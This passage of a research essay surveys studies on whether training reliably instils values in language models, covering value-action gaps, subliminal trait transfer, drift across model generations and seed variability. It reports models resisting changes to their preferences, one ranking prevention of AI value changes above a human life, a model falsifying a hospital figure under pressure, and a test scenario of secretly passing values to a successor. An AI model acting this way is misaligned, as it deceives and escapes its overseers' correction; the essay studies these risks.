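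*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traces moral content inside OLMo-3, an open language model, at 25 points in its pretraining and post-training. A simple classifier could detect this content in the model's internal activity with 100% accuracy at every point, even before post-training. Post-training changed the orientation of a representation that already existed. The perfect scores suggest that the test was easy, so it doesn't follow that the model could judge hard cases well.

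Models can also connect values to actions. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write responses expressing different values, such as security or benevolence. When the researchers named a value and asked for the response that best matched it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. On a standard questionnaire about values, the average priorities of ten models also had a correlation of 0.91 with those of 47 people.

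A model can know about values without holding them, just as a novelist can describe cruelty without being cruel. This knowledge makes both the intended values and those of villains easier to reach, because training only has to connect the model's behaviour to something it already represents.

Recognising ordinary examples of a value is also easier than judging strange ones. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get a noisy pattern that people can't recognise. Similarly, a system that searched for the action that scored highest on its learned measure of kindness might find one that nobody would call kind.

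Huang and colleagues measured how far models act on the values they state by comparing their answers on a questionnaire with the advice they chose when nobody named a value. The average correlation was only 0.32, but it was 0.41 for people, so the models were not much less consistent than humans. Part of the mismatch between answers and advice may also come from comparing two very different tasks, because what someone values personally need not be the best advice for a stranger.

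*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked older models whether they agreed with a value in a particular setting, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Its statement and action conflicted in only about 15% of cases, but the score is lower than this suggests because it depends heavily on the values the model rejected, which were a minority.

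A more direct test is whether a model does what it has judged to be wrong. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which doing the wrong thing brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office, and the average emergency wait was 38 minutes. Reporting a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, a small version of OLMo-3 chose to report the true figure, but when it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

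Over a larger set of scenarios, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of cases, compared with 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. These percentages overstate how often this happens in general, because most of the scenarios were ones in which the model had behaved inconsistently. The difference between them is also uncertain, and the margin of error just reaches zero. A more sensitive measure, which used the probabilities the model gave to each option, showed a smaller effect that was clearly above zero. (Even without pressure, the comparison was uneven, because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once.)

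Whether this gap appeared depended on post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights, had no detectable gap. Pretraining had given both models the same knowledge of right and wrong, so the developers' later choices affected whether the model acted on it. This is good news for a developer who measures the gap and tries to close it, but it also means that developers can't count on good moral knowledge to produce good behaviour.

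Two of the models acted differently from how they judged they should, and reasoning about the stakes before acting brought both closer to their own judgements. But when following a written rule would hurt someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models state their values and then write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios. A gap between the stated values and the dialogue remained even when the models reasoned explicitly. Reasoning therefore seems to narrow such gaps in some settings without reliably closing them.

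### Whether evolution missed a target

Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Pope gave this example little weight because evolution shapes brains only indirectly. Another reply is that reproductive fitness was never a target, so evolution can't have missed it.

Fitness measures how successfully organisms, or the genes they carry, leave copies in later generations. Suppose a breeder lets only light-coloured moths reproduce. Genes for lightness spread, so they have high fitness, but the breeder was aiming for light moths and may never have heard of fitness. Their fitness only reflects how strongly the breeder favoured them. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, genes for darkness would have had high fitness instead.

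The same calculation applies to natural selection, although there is no breeder. In England, dark moths did better where soot had blackened the trees, and light moths did better again when the air cleared. Whichever colour was doing better at the time had high fitness.

On this view, the right test is whether people still have the traits that selection favoured, such as wanting sex, wanting children and looking after them. Most people do. Foraging peoples also limited the size of their families, sometimes by killing newborns, so people were weighing children against other things long before modern contraception. The human case would then be weak evidence that selecting for a trait produces it and that it lasts. An AI might do better than people, because evolution selected people for many competing desires, while developers could select an AI for good values alone.

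Critics can accept most of this biology and still think the reply misses the point. Each moth colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproductive success describes what selection favoured better than either colour does. Human drives likewise spread because they led to surviving children in the conditions of the time. People still have those drives, but in rich countries they now lead to far fewer children. Similarly, a drive in an AI could produce good behaviour while people can switch the system off, and very different behaviour once they can't.

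Both sides agree that a drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far behaviour moves when conditions change. The hopeful side points to people who have somewhat fewer children but mostly still want them, while the worried side expects an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. Evidence from humans can't settle this, partly because low birth rates are very recent by evolutionary standards.

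Developers could end up rewarding either the trait they want or something that usually accompanies it, depending on what their graders can see. Rewarding politeness is like breeding light moths, because politeness is visible in the answer. Rewarding what looks true to a grader is more like natural selection favouring drives that usually led to children, because answers that look true are usually, but not always, honest. Developers also reward the same model for working code, correct answers and satisfied users. Even if each reward produces the intended disposition and it lasts, what the model does when these dispositions conflict depends on how it weighs them, and the graders may never have scored that weighting.

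## Systems that influence their own training

The system being trained can also push training away from the developers' target and towards a different one. The transfer argument assumes that this doesn't happen. That is safe to assume for embryos but not for language models, which now produce much of the data, many of the scores and some of the research used to build their successors. However, organisms are less passive than this contrast suggests.

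### How organisms shape their own development

*Anolis* lizards get their heat from their surroundings and move to warmer places when it is cold. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* calls this buffering, because it partly protects the lizards from the cold. Other animals alter their surroundings by making nests, burrows or webs, which biologists call niche construction.

A parent's experience can change how its young develop. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, gives the example of water fleas, which grow a spiked helmet when they detect chemicals released by predatory fly larvae. The offspring of exposed parents may grow the helmet even where there are no larvae. Mallard embryos also influence their own development by learning from calls they make themselves.

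An animal's influence on its own development usually makes that development more reliable, because evolution shaped the animal's preferences. Lizards that sought out cold places in cold weather, for example, presumably left fewer descendants. A language model's influence on its own training has not been shaped by this kind of selection.

Organisms also can't redesign the process that forms them, and each generation restarts from a genome that keeps almost nothing its parents learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, the results are lost at death. People pass on some of what they learn through culture, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.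 Culture changes what children learn, but they still start from much the same genome as their parents, and people have so far been unable to redesign the brain that does the learning.

### How a model can affect its own training

In reinforcement learning, a model influences its own training because graders can only reward answers that it gives. Suppose a model admits a mistake in one attempt out of 1,000, and the developers collect eight attempts at each question. Graders will have an admission to reward on fewer than one question in a hundred. The model's existing habits therefore limit which new habits training can strengthen, even if the model doesn't intend this.

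Models also write and grade training data. Claude, for example, wrote and revised the advice on ethical dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used to improve its behaviour. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites cases in which models generated over 98% of the data for alignment training. Pope considers this the riskier kind of feedback, because current models get their values much more from their data than from the design of the network. He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. He is less confident about the long-term effects of training each model on the previous one's output.

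Finally, models help build their successors. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind both figures, and people supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which models carry out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities and decide which systems to release.

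An outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports the impression that this work matters. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.)

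The 26% figure probably overstates Claude's influence over the values of the next model. Much AI research makes training faster or cheaper, for example by finding a better way to spread a calculation across many chips, and this work gives a model little chance to affect its successor's values. A model has much more influence when it writes the examples of good behaviour, even if it does a smaller share of the work.

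There is also some evidence that models sometimes take their own training into account when they act. But a model can pass something on to its successors without being aware of its training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning suggest that developers who train one model on another's output can't always remove everything undesirable by filtering the data first. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student had not seen the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal,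 it often named the teacher's. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in similar experiments with owls, students also brought up owls in answers to everyday questions.

The effect generally requires teacher and student to start from the same model, or from models that behave alike. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough step towards imitating it, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective. Training a student on number sequences generated by an owl-loving copy of itself would therefore tend to push the student towards owls.

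Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Transmission was strongest at an intermediate number of added weights, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the original weights instead. Transmission also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, students trained with a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of their answers when the same prompt was present. Without a prompt, the figure was 13%, close to the 9% for a model with no such training. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and neither did any preference in tests with the model Llama 3.1.

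So subliminal learning may be rare in practice. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the effect there also depends on LoRA.

A model may not need to write the training data to pass on its traits. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher passed on misbehaviour when it only scored text that the student had produced. This setup is closer than the number experiments to how developers use models as graders. The number experiments show that filtering can fail, but they don't show that whole value systems pass through lists of numbers, because an animal preference is a much simpler trait than a moral outlook.

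### Whether small errors shrink or grow

Passing on a flaw once does little harm if each later generation has less of it. Suppose, as before, that the intended value is 1.0 and anything between 0.9 and 1.1 is acceptable. A model ends up at 0.95, a deviation of 0.05, and each round of training multiplies the deviation by a factor g:

deviation after n rounds = 0.05 × gⁿ

If g is 0.8, the deviation falls to about 0.005 after ten rounds. If g is 1.2, it leaves the acceptable range after four rounds and reaches about 0.31 after ten. The starting model is the same in both cases, so testing that model alone would not reveal the value of g.

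Shrinking the existing error in each round of training won't eliminate it if each round also adds new error in the same direction, for example because the graders always slightly prefer flattering answers.

| Effect of each round on the deviation | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Multiplies it by 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Multiplies it by 0.8, then adds 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

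In the bottom row, the deviation levels off at 0.03 / (1 − 0.8), or 0.15. It would reach 0.15 from any starting point, which is a kind of buffering, but that value is outside the acceptable range.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured something like g for subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, and trained the next copy on that copy's numbers, continuing for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never did. From the first student to the fifth, each generation kept on average 86% of its predecessor's rate, and from the fifth to the tenth, 93%. So g stayed below 1 but rose towards it, and the researchers couldn't tell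 whether the preference would eventually disappear. They had chosen two of their three chains because those teachers produced unusually usable data, so a typical chain might not transmit the preference as well.

When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Yet its internal activity still differed from the original model's in roughly the same direction as the first teacher's did. Adding that difference to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the prompt. A developer who tested the tenth generation only without the prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

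How larger changes in character develop depends on how the rounds of training are connected. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. When every round restarted from the original model and trained it only to imitate the previous model's text, the traits mostly faded or held steady. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs where the models wrote free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to the number of initial examples. With 24 examples of belief in luck, the trait grew in some runs on chat answers, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round.

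The traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. Each round started from the previous round's weights. When the researchers used the same kind of pairs but restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

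This suggests that g depends partly on whether changes accumulate in the weights and partly on whether something keeps rewarding movement away from the starting point. Restarting from the original model resembles the way each new animal develops from a genome. Current AI development combines restarting with accumulation. Developers normally pretrain new models from random weights, but they may also update a released model many times using feedback from its users.

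Roe and colleagues point to a natural limit on a trait's growth, since a trait that grows often ruins the model's writing. One of their superstitious models ended up replying mostly with strings of lucky emojis, and no developer would release such a model. But this limit was weakest under continued preference training, where growth was most reliable. There, the models' writing stayed fairly coherent in most of the runs where belief in luck grew. A gradual shift towards flattery might do even less damage to a model's writing.

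### Why keeping the original data matters

Repeated training on model output can also cause a general decline called model collapse, in which each generation makes new errors and loses some of the variety in the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens because model-written text is added or because it replaces the earlier text. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write as many stories as the original collection contained. The next model's errors on held-back stories increased with every round when the new stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

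A simple case shows why. Suppose that each model estimates one number from its data, and that each new batch of data contains an independent random error. If the new batch replaces the old ones, every error passes on in full, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n units. If developers keep all the batches, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data. Its error then shifts the estimate by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error:

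1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

After ten rounds this comes to about 1.55 units, compared with 10 units when each batch replaces the last. It never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow.

The result has limits. In an experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on the growing mixture can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. The sum also assumes that errors are random and so partly cancel, whereas graders who always prefer flattery would bias every batch in the same direction.

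Gilestro treats the same problem as a case of population genetics, in which rare variants disappear from small populations by chance. In his model, what preserves variety is the number of real examples added in each generation, rather than their share of the data. If m is that number and most of the data comes from the previous model, the variety that survives is about

2m / (2m + 1)

of the original. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the variety, and ten preserve 95%, whether the rest of the data consists of hundreds of examples or millions.

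Ten examples would be far too few to protect anything rare, though. If one in 10,000 real examples concerns how to treat people who can't speak for themselves, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Developers can do better by choosing examples deliberately. In Gilestro's simulations, real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7%. In the same simulations, a lineage that adopted its own impoverished output as the new standard never recovered what it had lost, even if it later received real data.

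Values may also drift before a model shows obvious signs of collapse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model for five rounds on biographies it had written. After the first round, one social bias score rose from 0.51 to 0.65, while the model's result on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, the bias score had doubled to 1.02 and the test result had fallen from 42% to 32%. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences, however, ended slightly lower than it began. The paper also reports that bias generally rose even when each round restarted from an earlier model, so the restarts that stopped most of the growth in Roe's experiments don't always work.

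GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories that kept Gerstgrasser's language models from declining. The stories worked because they stayed the same, regardless of who wrote them. A fixed set of moral examples could likewise keep the values of successive models from drifting, but each model would also learn any mistakes in those examples.

### Whether a good system would correct itself

A more optimistic view is that a system with good values would help remove its own errors. A model that cared about honesty and learned that it tended to flatter people would want its developers to fix this, and might help them. If each model did the same for the next, models' influence on their own training would push g below 1. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that models will discover solutions to alignment that people have not yet reached, or will be wise enough to halt development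 if they can't find any. The essay also considers the opposite outcome, in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors.

Models are already good at finding some kinds of error. Anthropic calculates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, whereas two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

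The scoring matters because it defined success for the agents. A flaw in a system's values is harder to find, since it can also distort the standard the system uses to judge itself. For example, a model that gives slightly too little weight to privacy will rate its successor's answers as acceptable even when they neglect privacy. If the model tries to preserve its current outlook, it will preserve this flaw too.

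In the numerical example, such a model treats 0.95 as the correct value and pulls its successors back to 0.95 whenever they drift. The deviation then stays at 0.05, which is better than growing to 0.31 and may be tolerable. But a model that started at 0.7 would hold its successors at 0.7 just as firmly, so how good the result is depends on the values the first model starts with.

Self-correction can still work when a flaw conflicts with the system's other values. Someone who believes in fairness, for example, may change their mind after noticing that they have been ignoring a group of people. A model might similarly detect a conflict between its neglect of privacy and its respect for consent. It would have no such reason to object to a flaw that fitted with its other values.

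Developers could therefore concentrate on one disposition, the willingness to let people correct the system even when it disagrees. If that disposition formed reliably, developers could repair many mistakes in the others later, so training would not have to get every part of human values right the first time. But a flaw in this disposition would keep developers from correcting all the other flaws. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about this danger, in which a model can secretly give its successor its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification.

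An AI's willingness to accept correction also helps only if somebody notices what needs correcting. If training multiplied a deviation by 1.2 in each round, people would have to remove a sixth of the enlarged deviation every time to keep it from growing. Graders that shared the deviation would remove none of it. The checking has to come from people or from systems with different errors, and people's time is already short. Anthropic reports that Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

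## How similar separately trained networks turn out

The four disanalogies weaken the comparison with embryos, but training might still be reliable for other reasons. Researchers can test this by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. If chance alone led to very different networks, it would be hard to believe that training canalizes anything as complicated as values. In practice, repeated runs tend to finish with nearly the same score, but their individual answers match much less closely.

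### Fifty runs of the same recipe

Pythia is a family of small open language models made for research. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models and added five existing ones, for ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same English text and settings, and only the random seed differed between runs of the same size.

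The runs developed in much the same way. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, the models stopped answering at random and their accuracy began to rise. When the researchers used statistics of the weights to divide each run into stages, runs of the same size mostly changed stage at about the same steps. Their final accuracy on multiple-choice tests was also similar. Only two of the fifty runs finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the training error had suddenly jumped in both. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, but two failures are too few to show that larger models fail more often.

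Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal answers. Two models that each get 60 questions out of 100 right may share all 60 of them or as few as 20. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore compared the answers themselves, using a measure called Cohen's kappa that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. For most of training, the runs had a kappa of about 0.5. If a test offers four options per question and the models choose each equally often, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of them.

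Kappa had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models knew very little. The researchers suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers. Agreement between runs fell as the models improved, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of success.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) studied the same models by comparing the probabilities that different runs gave to each possible next word. The runs became more alike at first, while they were learning how common each word is and ignoring the context. Their predictions then diverged sharply as they began to use the context, even though every run was getting better at predicting the text. After about step 2,000, the runs slowly became more alike again. This happened faster in larger models, while runs of the smallest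 ended about as different from each other as they had started.

This trend with size is encouraging for anyone who expects large models to be reliable. (One of Fehlauer and colleagues' five runs at the largest size was one of the two outliers, so normal runs of that size may be more alike than their figures suggest.) But the models converged mainly on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended up less alike than before training. People mostly discuss values in nouns, verbs and adjectives, though two models can differ in their next-word predictions without differing in their values.

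### One changed weight

Different seeds change everything random about a run at once, so they don't show how large a disturbance has to be to affect the outcome. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained an image-recognition network up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then finished training both networks on the same data in the same order, so that any difference at the end came from that one change.

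To tell whether the two finished networks had reached the same solution, they blended them. A blend might take each weight as 50% of its value in one network and 50% of its value in the other. If both networks lie in the same valley, the blends between them should also perform well. If they lie in different valleys, the straight line between them crosses a ridge, where the error is high. The height of that ridge is the loss barrier. For two networks with weights θ and θ′, it is the largest value of

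error(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α error(θ) − (1 − α) error(θ′)

as α goes from 0 to 1. For example, if both networks have an error of 0.1 and the worst blend has an error of 2.1, the barrier is 2.0.

Changing a single weight at the very start of training produced a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them just 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial random weights to produce any barrier. In Waddington's picture, the ball passes almost all of its forks very early in its descent, and the valley walls rise quickly after that.

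The barrier could be misleading in two ways. A network's neurons can swap places without changing what it computes, so two networks that do the same thing may look different. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any such swaps, but the barriers remained. Straight lines may also exaggerate how separate the solutions are, because other research suggests that curved paths without barriers connect most good solutions. Still, the networks did seem to compute different things. Pairs with higher barriers between them had less similar internal activity, and averaging the outputs of two networks generally improved accuracy more when their activity was less similar, as one would expect if they were making different mistakes.

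All of these networks reached similar accuracy, so their sensitivity to one weight is compatible with the consistent scores of the Pythia models. Training seems to canalize a network's performance but not which of many solutions it finds.

The results for fine-tuning matter more for values, because developers shape a model's character mostly after pretraining. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. If a company fine-tunes one pretrained model several times, the versions will therefore tend to stay close together. But more pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called MultiBERT from three points in its pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the longest-pretrained version had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a more modern model, on maths problems, it also sometimes became less stable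 with more pretraining. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Preferences that become more alike

None of these experiments measured anything like a preference. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' preferences and found that they grow more alike as the models become more capable. The models came from different companies, so they differed in much more than their random seeds.

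They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly showed 23 models two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, reversing the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because models don't always answer consistently, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing x over y is

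P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average 1 higher than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If the gap is 3, the figure is 98%.

This formula fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and the larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another. Someone who hopes that training is as reliable as biological development could take this as evidence that capable models are all converging on the same values.

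Even if separately trained networks do converge, they may converge on the wrong values. Judging by its choices, GPT-4o would have traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed. Developers probably didn't intend any of this, so convergence would be a problem if it gave every company's models the same unintended preferences.

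Critics have since questioned whether these preferences are values. One early objection was that some models just pick option A. The researchers replied that if a model still picks A when the two outcomes are swapped, this shows indifference between them, and their method records it that way.

A more serious objection is that the preferences depend on what the model is doing at the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 50 outcomes and five models, but asked for some of the choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the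 other was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

So the stable preferences are largely those in easy comparisons, such as saving a life over receiving money. This resembles the agreement among 60 human societies that bravery and returning favours are good. The trade-offs that people argue about are much less stable, and two models with very similar overall rankings could still handle them differently.

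Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect a model's other behavior. After confirming that seven models had consistent preferences, they gave each one writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The models did no better when they had ranked the outcome highly. Blind judges preferred the work written for those outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%.

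This is strong evidence that a ranking in a forced choice needn't act as a goal. It doesn't show that models lack values, because a model that always does its best work, whatever the prize, may be exactly what its developers wanted. The models also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, so at least one disposition carried over between kinds of situation. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models picked their highest-ranked option in over 60% of open-ended questions. The preferences seem to affect what models choose more than how hard they work.

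### Shared data or buffering

If capable models do have similar preferences, the cause could be buffering or just similar training data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is the data.

Similarity alone can't decide between these explanations. Suppose that a model's utility for each outcome is the sum of a part common to all models and a part that reflects what is unusual about its own training data. Let C be the spread of the common part across outcomes, D the spread that the unusual data would cause without buffering, and k the fraction of D that buffering lets through. The correlation between two models is then

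C² / (C² + k²D²)

If C is 1, a correlation of 0.9 could arise with no buffering (k = 1) and data that differed only slightly (D = 1/3). It could also arise if the data differed three times as much (D = 1) and buffering removed two thirds of the effect (k = 1/3). The correlation depends only on k times D, so finding k requires knowing how much the data differed.

Similar models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models that rated transcripts of school lessons agreed with one another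 more than with expert human raters. Buffering could also produce shared errors if it held every model to the same wrong outcome. But shared training text, shared network designs and similar post-training are simpler explanations, and all of them would leave D small.

The values that models express when giving advice are even more alike. Huang and colleagues averaged each model's choices over 3,000 requests for advice to get a profile of ten values, and the profiles of any two of their ten models correlated at 0.99 or higher. People's profiles varied widely. However, averaging over thousands of requests removes most of the disagreement about particular ones, so models with nearly identical profiles could still give the same person different advice.

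Comparisons of networks' internal activity haven't settled how similar separately trained models become. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, trained models scored 0.61, while models with random weights scored 0.86. Training had made the models less similar, and the paper attributes the remaining similarity to their shared design and data. Other researchers argue that capable models converge on a common way of representing the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that much of this dispute comes from different definitions of similarity, and that the training procedure and its objective determine which kinds of similarity recur reliably from run to run.

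To measure buffering properly, researchers would have to change the data on purpose and see whether the outcome stayed put.

### Cognitive biases across seeds and data

One study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), has done this for something fairly close to values. It measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning that language models show as people do. In anchoring, for example, a model tends to allocate more if it has just read the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" Each score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means a bias in the unexpected direction.

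Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions, and the models' biases differed. On one measure of the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds believable, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the fine-tuned OLMo −0.32. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own instructions with three seeds, then swapped the instructions and repeated the fine-tuning.

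Chance made a moderate difference. Some biases were steady, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over three seeds gave a pattern that resembled the developers' own version of each model, but the correlations were only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. (Part of the gap may come from the cheaper form of fine-tuning that the researchers used.)

After the researchers swapped the instructions, models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. The researchers scored each grouping from 0, meaning no real grouping, to 1, meaning tight, well-separated groups. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03, so even the grouping by pretraining was loose. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

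This looks like real buffering, because the pattern of biases partly persisted when the researchers changed the fine-tuning data. But if values behave like these biases, developers will have trouble using post-training to remove whatever values pretraining put there. However, nobody was trying to instil the cognitive biases, whereas developers put a great deal of effort into training a model's values.

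Other experiments also show that the effect of a fine-tuning seed depends on what one measures. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the variance in accuracy across five seeds was 18.2 on one language task and 0.07 on another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models were trained on mixtures of political opinions, and their agreement with one party typically varied between seeds by 0.01 to 0.08. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning made models more willing to produce harmful answers whatever the seed, though the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, one small model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

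Itzhak and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much. Their results therefore don't show how much a model would change if its pretraining were repeated with a different seed. If a company pretrains one model and fine-tunes it ten times, all ten versions share the same random effects of pretraining. They could be very similar to one another and still differ from a model produced by a second pretraining run.

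### Equal scores and different behaviour

Machine learning researchers noticed years ago that networks with equally good scores can have learned different things. Van der Wal and colleagues cite studies from 2020 onwards in which changing only the seed led to substantially different results. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called the problem underspecification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data equally well. The two networks that drew the same skull in the Picbreeder comparison are an example. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary testing is therefore not enough for AI safety, because two models can pass the same tests by different methods and then behave differently in a situation the tests didn't cover.

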